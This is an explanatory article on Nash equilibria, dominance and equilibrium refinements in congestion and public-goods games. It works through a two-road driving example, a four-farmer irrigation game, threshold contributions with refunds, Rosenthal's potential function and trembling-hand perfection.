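# Nash equilibria in congestion and public-goods games where cooperation is a dominated strategy

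## Congestion games, public-goods games and dominated strategies

Game theory studies situations in which each person's result depends on others' choices as well as their own. A congestion game models people choosing among shared facilities, such as roads, that serve each user less well as more people use them. A public-goods game models people deciding whether to pay towards something that benefits all of them, such as an irrigation canal. In some games of both kinds, the choice that helps the group is never the better one for the person who makes it. To predict what players will do, economists and computer scientists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. It is named after the mathematician John Nash, who defined it in 1950. Whether an equilibrium can include any cooperation depends on whether helping the group always leaves the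 helper worse off or sometimes makes no difference to them.

### Two drivers and two roads

Ann and Ben each drive from a suburb to a station, and each picks a road without knowing the other's pick. The slow road takes 2 units of time however many cars are on it. The fast road takes as many units as it has users, so a driver alone on it needs 1 and two drivers need 2 each. Each cares only about their own travel time, and they play once. The table gives each driver's travel time in all four cases.

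| | Ben takes the slow road | Ben takes the fast road |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann takes the slow road** | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 1 |
| **Ann takes the fast road** | Ann 1, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 2 |

Ann and Ben are the players of this game, and the two roads are their strategies. A player can also choose between the roads at random, for instance by tossing a coin, which is called a mixed strategy. If Ben takes the slow road, Ann's travel time is 1 on the fast road and 2 on the slow one. If Ben takes the fast road, her travel time is 2 on either road. So the fast road is never worse for Ann, and it is better when Ben takes the slow one.

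A strategy strictly dominates another if it is better for the player whatever the others do. It weakly dominates the other if it is never worse and is better in at least one case. The fast road weakly dominates the slow road for both Ann and Ben, since the table is symmetric.

To find the Nash equilibria among the four cells, one asks in each cell whether either driver would save time by switching alone. In symbols, a set of choices s is an equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ,

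cᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where cᵢ is the cost to player i and s₋ᵢ stands for the choices of everyone else. Both drivers on the slow road is no equilibrium, because either could switch and pay 1 instead of 2. Both on the fast road is one: a driver who left would still pay 2. But the two cells in which the drivers split up are equilibria too. The driver on the slow road pays 2 and would pay 2 on the fast road, while the other pays 1 and would only lose by moving. The sign in the definition is "less than or equal to", so a tie is enough to hold a player in place. All three equilibria of the table depend on such a tie, and none of them is strict, meaning that every player would do worse by changing.

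The social cost of an outcome is the sum of all players' costs. It is 4 when both drivers take the same road, fast or slow, and 3 when they split. If Ann moves to the slow road from the equilibrium where both take the fast road, the total falls from 4 to 3, which makes the slow road the cooperative strategy. Ann's own cost stays the same, and the whole saving goes to Ben. If Ben then moved too, the total would return to 4, so the social cost is lowest with exactly one cooperator.

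The outcome in which both drivers take the fast road is also Pareto-inferior, meaning that some other outcome makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. It is not strictly Pareto-inferior, which would require an outcome that is better for everyone. Both drivers would be better off only if each were alone on the fast road, which is impossible.

Ties like Ann's are easy to mishandle, even in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation. There, two players each cooperate or defect. A lone defector does best, followed by two cooperators, then two defectors, and a lone cooperator does worst, so defection strictly dominates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) also describes a "weak" version that permits some ties, and states that mutual defection is still its only Nash equilibrium. That is mistaken. Take payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and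 1 in the order just given. A lone cooperator gets 1 and would get 1 by defecting, while the other player gets 3 and would drop to 2 by cooperating. Neither gains by changing, so one player cooperating and one defecting is an equilibrium, just as one driver on each road is. (The two-road game has a further tie and falls outside even the weak version, since two drivers on the slow road fare no better than two on the fast one.)

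### Resources, loads and very large numbers of drivers

Robert Rosenthal introduced the general class of congestion games in 1973. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. A finite number of players share a set of resources, and each strategy is a subset of those resources, such as the road segments that make up a route through a city. The load xₑ on a resource e is the number of players who use it. Each resource has a cost function cₑ that depends only on the load and is usually assumed to be nonnegative and never to decrease as the load rises. A player's cost is the sum of cₑ(xₑ) over the resources in that player's strategy, and the social cost is the sum of xₑ·cₑ(xₑ) over all resources.

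In the two-road game the resources are the two roads, with cost functions 2 and x. When the drivers split, the formula gives 1·1 + 1·2 = 3, as before. The definition makes the cost of a resource depend only on how many players use it, not on who they are. Rosenthal used this restriction to prove that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises. His proof relies on what is now called a potential function, a single quantity that changes by exactly the mover's own change in cost whenever one player switches.

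In Sakos (2025), *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, n drivers choose between a slow road that costs n and a fast road that costs the number of its users; Ann and Ben are the case n = 2. Everyone taking the fast road is an equilibrium, with social cost n². So is any outcome with exactly one driver on the slow road, with social cost n² − n + 1, because that driver's cost is n on either road. If two drivers take the slow road, either can reduce their cost from n to n − 1 by switching, so at most one driver cooperates in equilibrium, however many drivers there are. For 100 drivers, the two equilibrium social costs are 10,000 and 9,901, while an even split between the roads would cost 7,500.

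Dividing all costs by n and letting n grow gives the continuum, or nonatomic, version of the game. The slow road now costs 1 and the fast road costs x, the share of drivers on it. No single driver noticeably affects x. The equilibrium here is a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no road in use costs more than any other available road. Whenever a positive share of drivers takes the slow road, x is below 1 and those drivers would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium has everyone on the fast road at a cost of 1. The lone driver on the slow road is now a share of zero. Social cost is the average cost, x·x + (1 − x)·1, which equals 1 at the equilibrium and reaches its minimum of 0.75 when half the drivers take each road.

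An even split leaves the slow half with the same cost as before, so this equilibrium is not strictly Pareto-inferior either. In some congestion games, though, everyone is worse off at equilibrium. The standard example is Braess's paradox, which Sakos works through in the continuum version. Two routes each have one segment whose cost equals the share of drivers on it and one with a fixed cost of 1, in opposite orders. Drivers divide evenly, so each has a cost of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. A new zero-cost link then lets drivers use both congestible segments and skip both fixed-cost ones. The new route replaces a fixed cost of 1 with a cost of at most 1, so it is never worse than either old route. Everyone takes it, and each driver's cost rises to 2.

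The two-road example goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), although Pigou gave it no numbers and used it to argue that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints the passage. Pigou imagined carts spreading over two roads until the "trouble" of driving was equal on both. He observed that moving a few carts from the crowded road to the other might greatly relieve those left behind, so a well-chosen tax on the crowded road would improve matters. In 1924, Frank Knight described one road as wide but badly surfaced and the other as narrow but good, and argued that a private owner of the narrow road would charge a toll that corrected the overuse. Pigou dropped the example from later editions, and transport economists revived it in the 1950s.

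In Pigou's and Knight's versions, traffic uses both roads at equilibrium, so neither road dominates the other. In the modern version, the fast road weakly dominates because the slow road is set to take exactly as long as the fast road does when everyone uses the fast road.

### Four farmers and a canal

The irrigation game in CORE Econ's *Public good games and cooperation*, a unit of an economics textbook, has no such tie. Four farmers each decide whether to contribute to a shared irrigation project. Each contribution costs the contributor 10 dollars and raises the value of the crop on each of the four farms, including the contributor's own, by 8 dollars. The numbers are now payoffs, so higher is better. The payoffs for Kim, one of the farmers, depend on how many of the other three contribute.

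| Other farmers who contribute | Kim contributes | Kim does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 22 | 24 |

If m others contribute, Kim gets 8(m + 1) − 10 by joining them and 8m by staying out. Staying out is always better by 2 dollars, because Kim pays 10 dollars to contribute and only 8 of them come back to Kim's own farm. Staying out therefore strictly dominates contributing. No Nash equilibrium contains a contribution, since any farmer who was contributing would gain 2 dollars by stopping. In the only equilibrium, nobody pays and everybody gets 0.

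Each contribution costs 10 and produces 32 for the group, a net gain of 22, and the gain is the same for the fourth contribution as for the first. On the roads, by contrast, the second cooperator cancelled the gain from the first. If all four farmers contribute, each gets 22 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 0. The equilibrium is therefore strictly Pareto-inferior, and CORE Econ accordingly describes the game as a prisoner's dilemma with more than two players.

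CORE Econ defines a public-good game more broadly, as one in which players can take an action that is costly to themselves but benefits all players, themselves included. This definition does not require the action to be dominated. If each contribution raised every crop by 11 dollars instead of 8, then in every row of the table Kim would earn 1 dollar more by contributing, and the farmers would still be playing a public-goods game. Whether an action is dominated depends on the particular payoffs, so it has to be checked case by case in both public-goods and congestion games.

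### Two meanings of "unstable"

Writers often call cooperation in such games unstable, by which they may mean one of two things. The first is that the cooperative outcome is not an equilibrium. van Damme (1994), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, calls an outcome self-enforcing if no player has an incentive to deviate when it is recommended to them. Universal contribution to the canal is not self-enforcing, because each of the four farmers can raise their payoff from 22 to 24 by not contributing while the others do. The outcome in which both drivers take the slow road is not self-enforcing either, for the same reason. In both games the incentive to deviate exists from the start, so cooperation can break down without any outside disturbance.

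The other meaning concerns equilibria that do not survive a small disturbance. Suppose Ann is on the slow road and Ben is on the fast one. Neither gains by changing. If Ben takes the slow road by mistake one time in a hundred, the fast road would cost Ann 0.99·2 + 0.01·1 = 1.99 on average, against 2 on the slow road, so she would do better to switch. Any chance of a mistake, however small, breaks the tie that kept her on the slow road. The equilibrium with both drivers on the fast road survives the same mistake, which only gives Ann a reason to stay there. The equilibrium in which the farmers contribute nothing also survives, because contributing costs a farmer 2 dollars more than it returns, whatever mistakes the neighbours make.

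Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, treated the question of which Nash equilibria are stable as a basic problem that the definition of equilibrium leaves open. The game theorist Igal Milchtaich defines a strategy as stable if players who switch from it to a nearby one lose by doing so on average, where the average is taken over different numbers of players having already switched. An equilibrium strategy can be unstable in this sense, and in general a stable strategy need not be an equilibrium strategy. Stability also depends on whether the disturbance is an isolated mistake or a gradual drift in behaviour as players learn. Piliouras and colleagues prove that under common models of learning, play moves away from certain inefficient equilibria of congestion games.

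In *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) call an equilibrium fragile when every player is indifferent between their present action and their action in the best outcome for the group. By that definition, even the equilibrium with both drivers on the fast road is fragile, because either driver could leave it without being worse off, although small mistakes push the drivers towards this equilibrium.

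The analysis of such a game starts with dominance, because a strictly dominated cooperative choice appears in no equilibrium and the search can end early. If cooperation is only weakly dominated, the analyst has to find every equilibrium and test whether each survives mistakes and learning. The analyst then measures the loss with the price of anarchy, which compares the social cost of the worst equilibrium with the lowest possible social cost. The last steps are to look for changes to the game that might reduce the loss and to compare the equilibria with how people actually behave.

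## Testing whether the cooperative choice is dominated

A dominance test compares a player's choices while holding everyone else's fixed. Suppose there are n identical players with two choices each, and that only the number of cooperators matters, not who they are. Let k be the number of other players who cooperate, which can be anything from 0 to n − 1, and let d(k) be the player's private gain from not cooperating:

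d(k) = payoff from not cooperating − payoff from cooperating, when k others cooperate.

In a game of costs, the equivalent is the cost of cooperating minus the cost of not cooperating. Either way, a positive d(k) means that the player does better by not cooperating. The test consists of working out all n values and looking at their signs:

- If d(k) is positive for every k, cooperation is strictly dominated.
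- If d(k) is never negative and is zero for some k but not all, cooperation is weakly dominated.
- If d(k) is positive for some k and negative for others, neither choice dominates.
- If d(k) is never positive, the same rules apply in reverse, and cooperation may be the dominant choice. If it is zero throughout, the player is always indifferent.

*Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) uses the same numbers with the opposite sign, to measure the gain from switching to cooperation. Its formulas appear below with the sign reversed.

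Checking these n cases is enough even when the others choose at random. A player who does not know how many others will cooperate faces a weighted average of the values d(k), which is positive if every d(k) is positive. If some of the values are zero and none is negative, the average is zero only when the player is certain to be in a case where d(k) = 0.

The analyst also has to establish which choice is the cooperative one, which d(k) does not show. Suppose Kim's 10 dollars raised her own crop by 8 dollars and did nothing for the other three farms. Her d(k) would still be 2, but her contribution would now reduce the group's total by 2 dollars. Piliouras and colleagues call two games strategically equivalent if the difference between each player's costs in the two games depends only on the other players' choices. Such games give every player the same incentives, and so the same d(k), but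 the totals for the group can be quite different. The analyst therefore also has to calculate how the group's total changes as players switch, starting from the outcome in which nobody cooperates.

### Linear public goods

In the irrigation game, d(k) is 2 for every k from 0 to 3, and each contribution raises the total by 22. The general linear game replaces the numbers with letters. A contribution costs the contributor c and returns r to each of the n members, so

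d(k) = rk − [r(k + 1) − c] = c − r,

and the group's total changes by nr − c. Contributing is therefore both good for the group and strictly dominated exactly when

r < c < nr.

The private return must be below the cost and the group return above it. For the farmers, the condition is 8 < 10 < 32. With four farms and a cost of 10, any return between 2.50 and 10 dollars per farm would satisfy it. Since the formula no longer depends on k, weak dominance cannot occur in a linear game. At r = c, every value of d(k) is zero and neither choice dominates the other.

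The effect of group size depends on whether the good's benefit is divided among the members. In a CORE Econ exercise on the irrigation game, three colleagues share the output of a project equally. Working produces £90 and costs the worker £40 of effort. The private return is £30, so d(k) = 10 and not working strictly dominates, although each person's work adds £50 to the total. With only two colleagues, the private return would be £45 and working would strictly dominate. In the canal example, each farm gets its 8 dollars regardless of the number of farms, so a fifth farmer would raise the group return but leave d(k) at 2.

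Many public goods are not linear. Ye, Zino and Cao (2026), in *Awareness in collective decision-making*, write the benefit to each player as a function ρ of the share of players who cooperate, and set the cost of cooperating at 1. This gives

d(k) = 1 − [ρ((k + 1)/n) − ρ(k/n)],

which is the cost of a contribution minus the extra benefit that it brings the contributor. If that extra benefit varies with k, the sign of d(k) can vary too. Suppose the first contribution to the canal raised each crop by 14 dollars, the second by 11, the third by 8 and the fourth by 5. Then d(k) would run −4, −1, 2, 5, and contributing would pay for a farmer as long as fewer than two others did. With the same four amounts in the opposite order, d(k) would run 5, 2, −1, −4, and contributing would pay only if at least two others did. Neither version has a dominant choice, even though four contributions together are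 worth 38 dollars to each farm, more than the 32 of the original game.

Peña and colleagues give the general rule for a fixed cost of contributing. d(k) is never negative if the cost is at least as high as the largest extra benefit, and never positive if the cost is no higher than the smallest. If the cost is strictly between the two, d(k) changes sign at least once, and exactly once if the extra benefits only rise or only fall.

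### The two-road game and its neighbours

With n drivers and a slow road that costs n, suppose k of the others take the slow road. The remaining n − 1 − k are on the fast road. A driver who joins them brings the load to n − k and pays n − k, against n on the slow road, so

d(k) = n − (n − k) = k.

This is zero when nobody else cooperates (k = 0), because adding the driver's own car then fills the fast road completely, and it is positive for every other k. The fast road therefore weakly dominates the slow one.

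The group calculation is more complicated for the drivers than for the farmers. A driver who moves to the slow road loses k and saves one unit for each of the n − 1 − k others on the fast road, so the social cost falls by n − 1 − 2k. With four drivers, the social cost falls from 16 to 13 to 12 as the first two move, then rises to 13 and 16 as the last two follow. The slow road still counts as the cooperative strategy, but once two drivers are on it, a third who joins them raises the group's cost as well as their own.

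If the travel time on the slow road is S instead of n, the same steps give d(k) = S − n + k. The table shows the result for four drivers when S is slightly above, exactly, and slightly below 4.

| Cost of the slow road | d(0) | d(1) | d(2) | d(3) | The slow road is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | strictly dominated |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | weakly dominated |
| 3.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | not dominated |

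Any S above n makes the dominance strict, and any S between 1 and n makes d(k) change sign. Weak dominance of the slow road occurs at the single value S = n. (At S = 1 there is a mirror image, where the slow road weakly dominates the fast one.)

The tie also disappears if drivers are unsure how many others will be on the road. Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2019), in *Price of Anarchy in Bernoulli Congestion Games with Affine Costs*, study congestion games in which each player takes part with a known probability, independently of the rest, and picks a strategy before knowing who will turn up. Suppose each driver in the two-road game travels with probability p. A driver who does travel and takes the fast road can expect to meet p(n − 1 − k) others there, so

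d(k) = n − [1 + p(n − 1 − k)] = (1 − p)(n − 1) + pk.

d(0) is also positive for any p below 1. If 100 drivers each stay at home one day in a hundred, d(0) is 0.99, so the fast road strictly dominates the slow one. The first driver to move to the slow road still lowers the expected social cost as long as p is above one half.

### Thresholds and refunds

Some public goods, such as a bridge, are useless unless they are completed. In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984) model a group whose members each decide whether to make a fixed contribution. Everyone gets the good if enough members contribute; otherwise nobody does. If the good is not provided, contributors lose their money in one variant and get it back in the other.

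Let the good be worth v to each person, let a contribution cost c, and let t be the number of contributions needed. Without refunds, a person's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly t − 1 of the others contribute. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, describe such a person as pivotal. A pivotal contributor pays c and gains v, while any other contributor pays c for nothing. Hence

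d(k) = c − v if k = t − 1, and d(k) = c otherwise.

If the good's value v exceeds the contribution c, d(k) is negative at the pivotal k and positive everywhere else, so neither choice dominates. If v is less than c, withholding strictly dominates. If v equals c, d(k) is zero at the pivotal k and withholding weakly dominates. This last case is the public-goods counterpart of the two-road game.

With refunds, a contributor pays only if the good is provided, so d(k) is zero whenever fewer than t − 1 others contribute. The pivotal value and the values for larger k stay the same. The next table shows this for three people, a good worth 5 to each and a contribution of 3.

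| Contributions needed | Refund on failure | d(0) | d(1) | d(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | no | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | yes | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| 3 | yes | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the last row, d(k) is never positive and is negative once, so contributing weakly dominates withholding. This is the reverse of the two-road game. A person who contributes either gets the money back or pays 3 for something worth 5, and so cannot end up worse off than by withholding. (The outcome in which nobody contributes is nonetheless still an equilibrium, held in place by the ties.)

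Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, separate two reasons for not contributing, which correspond to the positive entries on either side of the pivotal one. If the effort would succeed anyway, a person can free ride on the others. If it is going to fail, a contributor loses the money and is, in their word, "suckered". A refund removes only the second reason. It therefore does not make contributing dominant when two contributions out of three are enough, because a third person still saves 3 by withholding if the other two pay. When all three must pay, nobody can free ride, so the refund removes the only reason not to contribute.

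The threshold also complicates the group calculation. If two contributions are needed and there is no refund, the first alone lowers the group's total from 0 to −3, and the second raises it to 9. Contributing is still the cooperative choice, but this is clear only when we compare the totals with zero and two contributors.

A choice can be undominated and still be unattractive in most circumstances. In the same game, where two contributions are needed and there is no refund, suppose a person thinks each of the two others will independently contribute with probability q. The chance of being pivotal is then 2q(1 − q), which is never more than one half. Contributing is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 3/5, the ratio of the contribution to the value of the good, so no value of q makes it worthwhile. Yet withholding does not dominate, because contributing is better when exactly one of the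 others contributes.

### Common errors

Testing for dominance means comparing the two choices at every value of k. Comparing them only against what the others are doing at present covers one value of k and tests for a Nash equilibrium. Suppose nobody is contributing to a threshold good that needs two contributions out of three, with no refund. Withholding is then better by 3, but it does not dominate, because at k = 1 contributing is better by 2. Checking a single case can also miss dominance that does exist. In the road game, each driver is exactly indifferent when everyone takes the fast road, so that case alone does not reveal the dominance. CORE Econ's treatment of the irrigation game begins with the case in which two other farmers contribute, then goes through all four cases. In a linear game, one case is enough to get the right answer, which may be why people get into the habit of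 checking only one.

Forgetting the player's own effect on congestion is harder to notice. A driver on the slow road who sees n − 1 − k cars on the fast road may compare that number with n and expect to save k + 1 by switching. The real saving is k, because the driver's own car adds one to the load. The error is only one unit, about 1 per cent of the travel time with 100 drivers, but it changes d(0) from 0 to 1. Weak dominance then looks strict, and the analysis omits all the equilibria with one driver on the slow road. Leaving out the driver's own car is correct only in the continuum version of the game.

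The same mistake is possible with public goods, where the number of contributors is k + 1 if the player contributes and k if not. Someone who leaves out the return on Kim's own farm will calculate d(k) as 10 instead of 2. Both figures are positive, so in the original game they will still conclude correctly that contributing is dominated. But if each contribution raises every crop by 11 dollars, the correct figure is −1, and they will conclude wrongly that contributing is dominated.

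An analyst cannot simply ignore a tie between the two roads, even though measured travel times are unlikely to be exactly equal, because the equilibrium depends on which way the costs differ. Piliouras and colleagues point out that the congestion games used to prove worst-case results are often tuned until the players are exactly indifferent, and that the character of the equilibrium changes when the payoffs move slightly. In the four-driver game, no driver uses the slow road in equilibrium if it costs 4.1, but exactly one does if it costs 3.9. An analyst who knows the cost only to within 0.1 does not know which of these games the drivers are playing, and should work through both as well as the tied case.

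Some ties come from the rules of the game, not from a numerical coincidence. In the refund game with all three contributions needed, d(0) and d(1) are zero because the refund rule returns the money. Raising the contribution from 3 to 3.1 changes d(2) to −1.9 but leaves d(0) and d(1) at zero. But if the organiser kept a handling fee of 0.01 from each refund, d(k) would be 0.01, 0.01 and −2 for k = 0, 1 and 2, and contributing would no longer dominate.

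## Finding every equilibrium and testing it against small mistakes

No player uses a strictly dominated strategy in equilibrium, even occasionally. If Kim contributed to the canal with probability 0.1, she would gain 20 cents on average by never contributing. Deleting a strictly dominated strategy therefore removes no equilibria. In the irrigation game, the only outcome left is that nobody pays. In the two-road game where the slow road's travel time is slightly more than n, the only outcome left is that every driver takes the fast road.

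When the slow road costs exactly n, deleting it still leaves only the outcome with everyone on the fast road. But Ann and Ben's game has two other pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises, and the deletion removes both. Every equilibrium of the reduced game is an equilibrium of the full game, because a deleted strategy was never better than one that remains. Under weak dominance, however, the full game can have equilibria that the reduced game lacks, so the analyst should find them all before deciding whether there is a good reason to discard any.

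With identical players and two choices, the pure equilibria depend on d(k), the private gain from not cooperating when k others cooperate. An outcome with m cooperators is an equilibrium if d(m − 1) ≤ 0, so no cooperator gains by stopping, and d(m) ≥ 0, so nobody else gains by starting. If nobody cooperates, only the condition on d(m) applies, and if everybody does, only the one on d(m − 1). In the two-road game d(k) = k, so the conditions hold only for m = 0 and m = 1.

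### Rosenthal's potential function

A city with many roads has far too many outcomes to check one by one, and it is not obvious that any of them is an equilibrium. Some games have no pure equilibrium at all. Rosenthal's potential function rules this out for congestion games. For each resource, add up what it would cost with one user, with two users, and so on up to its present load, then add these sums together:

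Φ = Σₑ [cₑ(1) + cₑ(2) + … + cₑ(xₑ)].

Suppose one player switches to a different set of resources. Resources in both the old and new sets keep the same load. For each resource the player leaves, Φ loses the term cₑ(xₑ), which was the player's cost there. For each resource the player joins, Φ gains the term cₑ(xₑ + 1), which is the player's new cost there. The change in Φ therefore equals the change in the player's cost.

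Suppose players switch one at a time, each only when this strictly lowers their own cost. Every switch lowers Φ, so play can never return to an earlier outcome. There are finitely many outcomes, so the switching has to stop, and it stops only at an outcome where nobody can gain by switching alone, which is a pure equilibrium. The proof doesn't require costs to be positive or to rise with the load.

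For Ann and Ben, the potential Φ is 2 + 2 = 4 when both take the slow road, 2 + 1 = 3 when they split, and 1 + 2 = 3 when both take the fast road. The last two values are equal because a lone driver on the slow road saves nothing by switching to the fast one.

With n drivers, moving one more driver to the slow road when k are already there raises Φ by d(k) = k. Moving m drivers to an empty slow road therefore raises Φ by 0 + 1 + … + (m − 1) = m(m − 1)/2. This is the number of pairs of drivers on the slow road. The table gives the results for ten drivers.

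| Drivers on the slow road | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential | 55 | 55 | 56 | 65 | 100 |
| Social cost | 100 | 91 | 84 | 75 | 100 |

The potential is lowest at the two kinds of pure equilibrium, while the social cost is lowest with five drivers on each road. If one driver then leaves the slow road, that driver's own cost falls by 4 and the potential falls from 65 to 61, but the social cost rises from 75 to 76. A switch that lowers the driver's own cost always lowers the potential, but it can raise or lower the social cost.

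If all ten drivers start on the slow road and leave one at a time, the first nine save 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 1. The last driver would save nothing, so has no reason to leave. If drivers switch only when they strictly gain, they therefore end up with one driver on the slow road and a social cost of 91, from any starting point where somebody is on that road. The equilibrium with a social cost of 100 arises only if play starts there or the last driver leaves despite the tie.

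In this game the process takes at most nine switches, but Rosenthal's proof gives no useful limit on the number in general. Computing a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any other problem of finding a local optimum by step-by-step improvement, as Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) note in their review of earlier work in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*. Fast methods do exist for road networks in which all drivers have the same origin and destination.

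### Why the farmers are also playing a congestion game

In 1996, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse of Rosenthal's result, that every finite game with an exact potential function like Rosenthal's is the same as some congestion game once the strategies are relabelled.

The irrigation game belongs to this class. A farmer who starts contributing always loses 2 dollars, so twice the number of contributors is a potential function. When the game is written as a congestion game, each farmer has a private resource that costs 2 and that the farmer uses only when contributing. There is also one resource for each ordered pair of farmers. For the pair of Kim and a neighbour, Kim always uses the resource, and the neighbour uses it only when not contributing. Its cost is −8 to a single user and 0 to each of two users. If the neighbour contributes, Kim is the only user and receives 8 dollars.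 If the neighbour does not, both use the resource and neither receives anything from it.

With four private resources and twelve shared ones, each farmer's cost is the negative of their payoff in the original game. For example, if all four farmers contribute, Kim's cost is 2 − 3·8 = −22. Rosenthal's proof applies to these resources as it does to roads, even though nothing gets crowded at them and some have negative costs.

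The same reasoning covers any game with identical players and two choices in which only the number of cooperators matters. The potential is zero when nobody cooperates and d(0) + d(1) + ... + d(k−1) when k players do. This potential is exact, so every such game has a pure equilibrium, including the threshold games with and without refunds.

### The full equilibrium set of the two-road game

Drivers may also randomise. Let qᵢ be the probability that driver i takes the slow road. Since d(k) = k, the average saving to driver i from taking the fast road equals the expected number of other drivers on the slow road, which is the sum of the other drivers' probabilities of taking it. In equilibrium, driver i can take the slow road with positive probability only if that sum is zero, so at most one driver can do so.

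Any outcome that meets this condition is an equilibrium. Suppose Ann takes the slow road with probability q and the other nine drivers always take the fast one. Ann's cost is 10 on either road, so every value of q is equally good for her. Each of the other drivers has an expected cost of 10 − q, which would rise to 10 if they switched to the slow road, so they have no reason to switch when q is positive and are indifferent when q is 0. The expected social cost is 100 − 9q, which falls from 100 to 91 as q rises from 0 to 1. The full set of equilibria is therefore the outcome with everyone on the fast road and, for each of the ten drivers, a range of outcomes in which that driver alone sometimes or always takes the slow road.

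The potential gives the same answer. When players randomise, Michou and colleagues use the expected value of Rosenthal's potential. In the ten-driver game this is 55 plus the sum of qᵢqⱼ over all pairs of drivers. Its minimum is 55, reached exactly when at most one driver has a positive qᵢ. They also prove that if the cost of every resource rises strictly with its load, there is only one equilibrium in which all players randomise with the same probabilities. Their theorem does not cover the two-road game, because the slow road has a fixed cost, but the conclusion still holds. If all ten drivers use the same probability q, the expected potential is 55 + 45q², which is lowest at q = 0.

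One reason to predict the costliest equilibrium is that in every other equilibrium, one driver behaves differently from nine others in an identical position, and nothing in the game determines which driver that is. If Ann and Ben both decided to be the exception, each would have a reason to switch back.

### Trembling hands

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed choosing among equilibria by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (Selten, 1975) deals with games played in several stages, where an equilibrium can include foolish choices in situations that never arise. If players sometimes err, every situation has some chance of arising, so these choices lower the expected payoff of the player who would make them. The idea also applies to games in which everyone chooses once and at the same time.

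A completely mixed strategy gives every choice a positive probability. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if some sequence of completely mixed strategies converges to it and each player's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies at every point in the sequence. Selten proved that at least one such equilibrium exists in every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

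With ten drivers, as with two, occasional mistakes by the others are enough to draw Ann off the slow road. If each of the other nine takes the slow road by mistake with probability ε, Ann saves 9ε on average by taking the fast one. If the probabilities differ, she saves their sum, which is still positive. However small the mistakes, taking the slow road is therefore never her best response, even if she does so only some of the time. The only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is the one with everyone on the fast road, which has the highest social cost of all the equilibria, 100.

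Ann's incentive to switch may be tiny. If each of the other drivers errs one time in a thousand, switching saves her 0.009 units, or about half a second on a ten-minute journey. The test shows which road a perfectly attentive driver would choose, but a real driver might not notice the difference.

The definition requires only that some sequence of mistakes support the equilibrium. A stronger version, strict perfection, requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to all sufficiently small mistakes. The equilibrium with everyone on the fast road also passes this test, as does any strict equilibrium, because a small enough chance of error cannot outweigh a definite loss from switching.

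The result for the two-road game follows from a general rule that, in a game written as a table of simultaneous choices, a perfect equilibrium never uses a weakly dominated strategy. Blume and Meier (2019) point out in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that the rule fails for Selten's concept in games with several stages. The two running games have one stage each, so the rule applies to both.

Trembles are mistakes in play. The equilibrium with everyone on the fast road looks less secure if the analyst has instead made a small mistake about the costs. Suppose the slow road takes 9.9 units instead of 10. Everyone taking the fast road is then no longer an equilibrium, but there is one close to it, in which each of the ten drivers takes the slow road with probability 1/90 and the expected social cost is 99. Now suppose the slow road takes 9.9 for Ann, who lives nearer to it, and 10.1 for everyone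 else. The slow road is then strictly dominated for the other nine drivers, and Ann strictly prefers it when they all take the fast road. The only equilibrium has Ann on the slow road and the others on the fast road, which is the outcome that the test against trembles ruled out.

*Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) is limited to regular equilibria, which shift only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. In almost every game, all equilibria are regular, but in the two-road game none are. Players in a regular equilibrium never use a weakly dominated strategy, which rules out every outcome with a driver on the slow road. They are also never indifferent between a strategy they use and one they don't, which rules out everyone taking the fast road, because each driver would then do equally well on the slow road. The case for the worst equilibrium, in which everyone takes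 the fast road, therefore depends on assuming that this tie is exact and that drivers' only mistakes are in which road they take.

### The refund game

Trembles can also select the best equilibrium for the group. In the three-person refund game, the good is worth 5 to each person, a contribution costs 3, and all three must contribute. The values of d(k) are 0, 0 and −2, so by the rule given earlier, the outcomes with zero, one and three contributors are pure equilibria. With one contributor, nobody gains by switching, because the contributor gets the money back and a second contribution would still not be enough. Two contributors is not an equilibrium, because the third person would gain 2 by contributing.

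If people randomise, contributing raises a person's expected payoff by 2 times the probability that both of the others contribute. If all three have a positive probability of contributing, each strictly gains by contributing, so all of them do so with certainty. In every other equilibrium, at most one person has a positive probability of contributing, because if two did, the third would gain by contributing too. The equilibria are therefore the same as those of the two-road game with three drivers, plus the outcome in which all three contribute.

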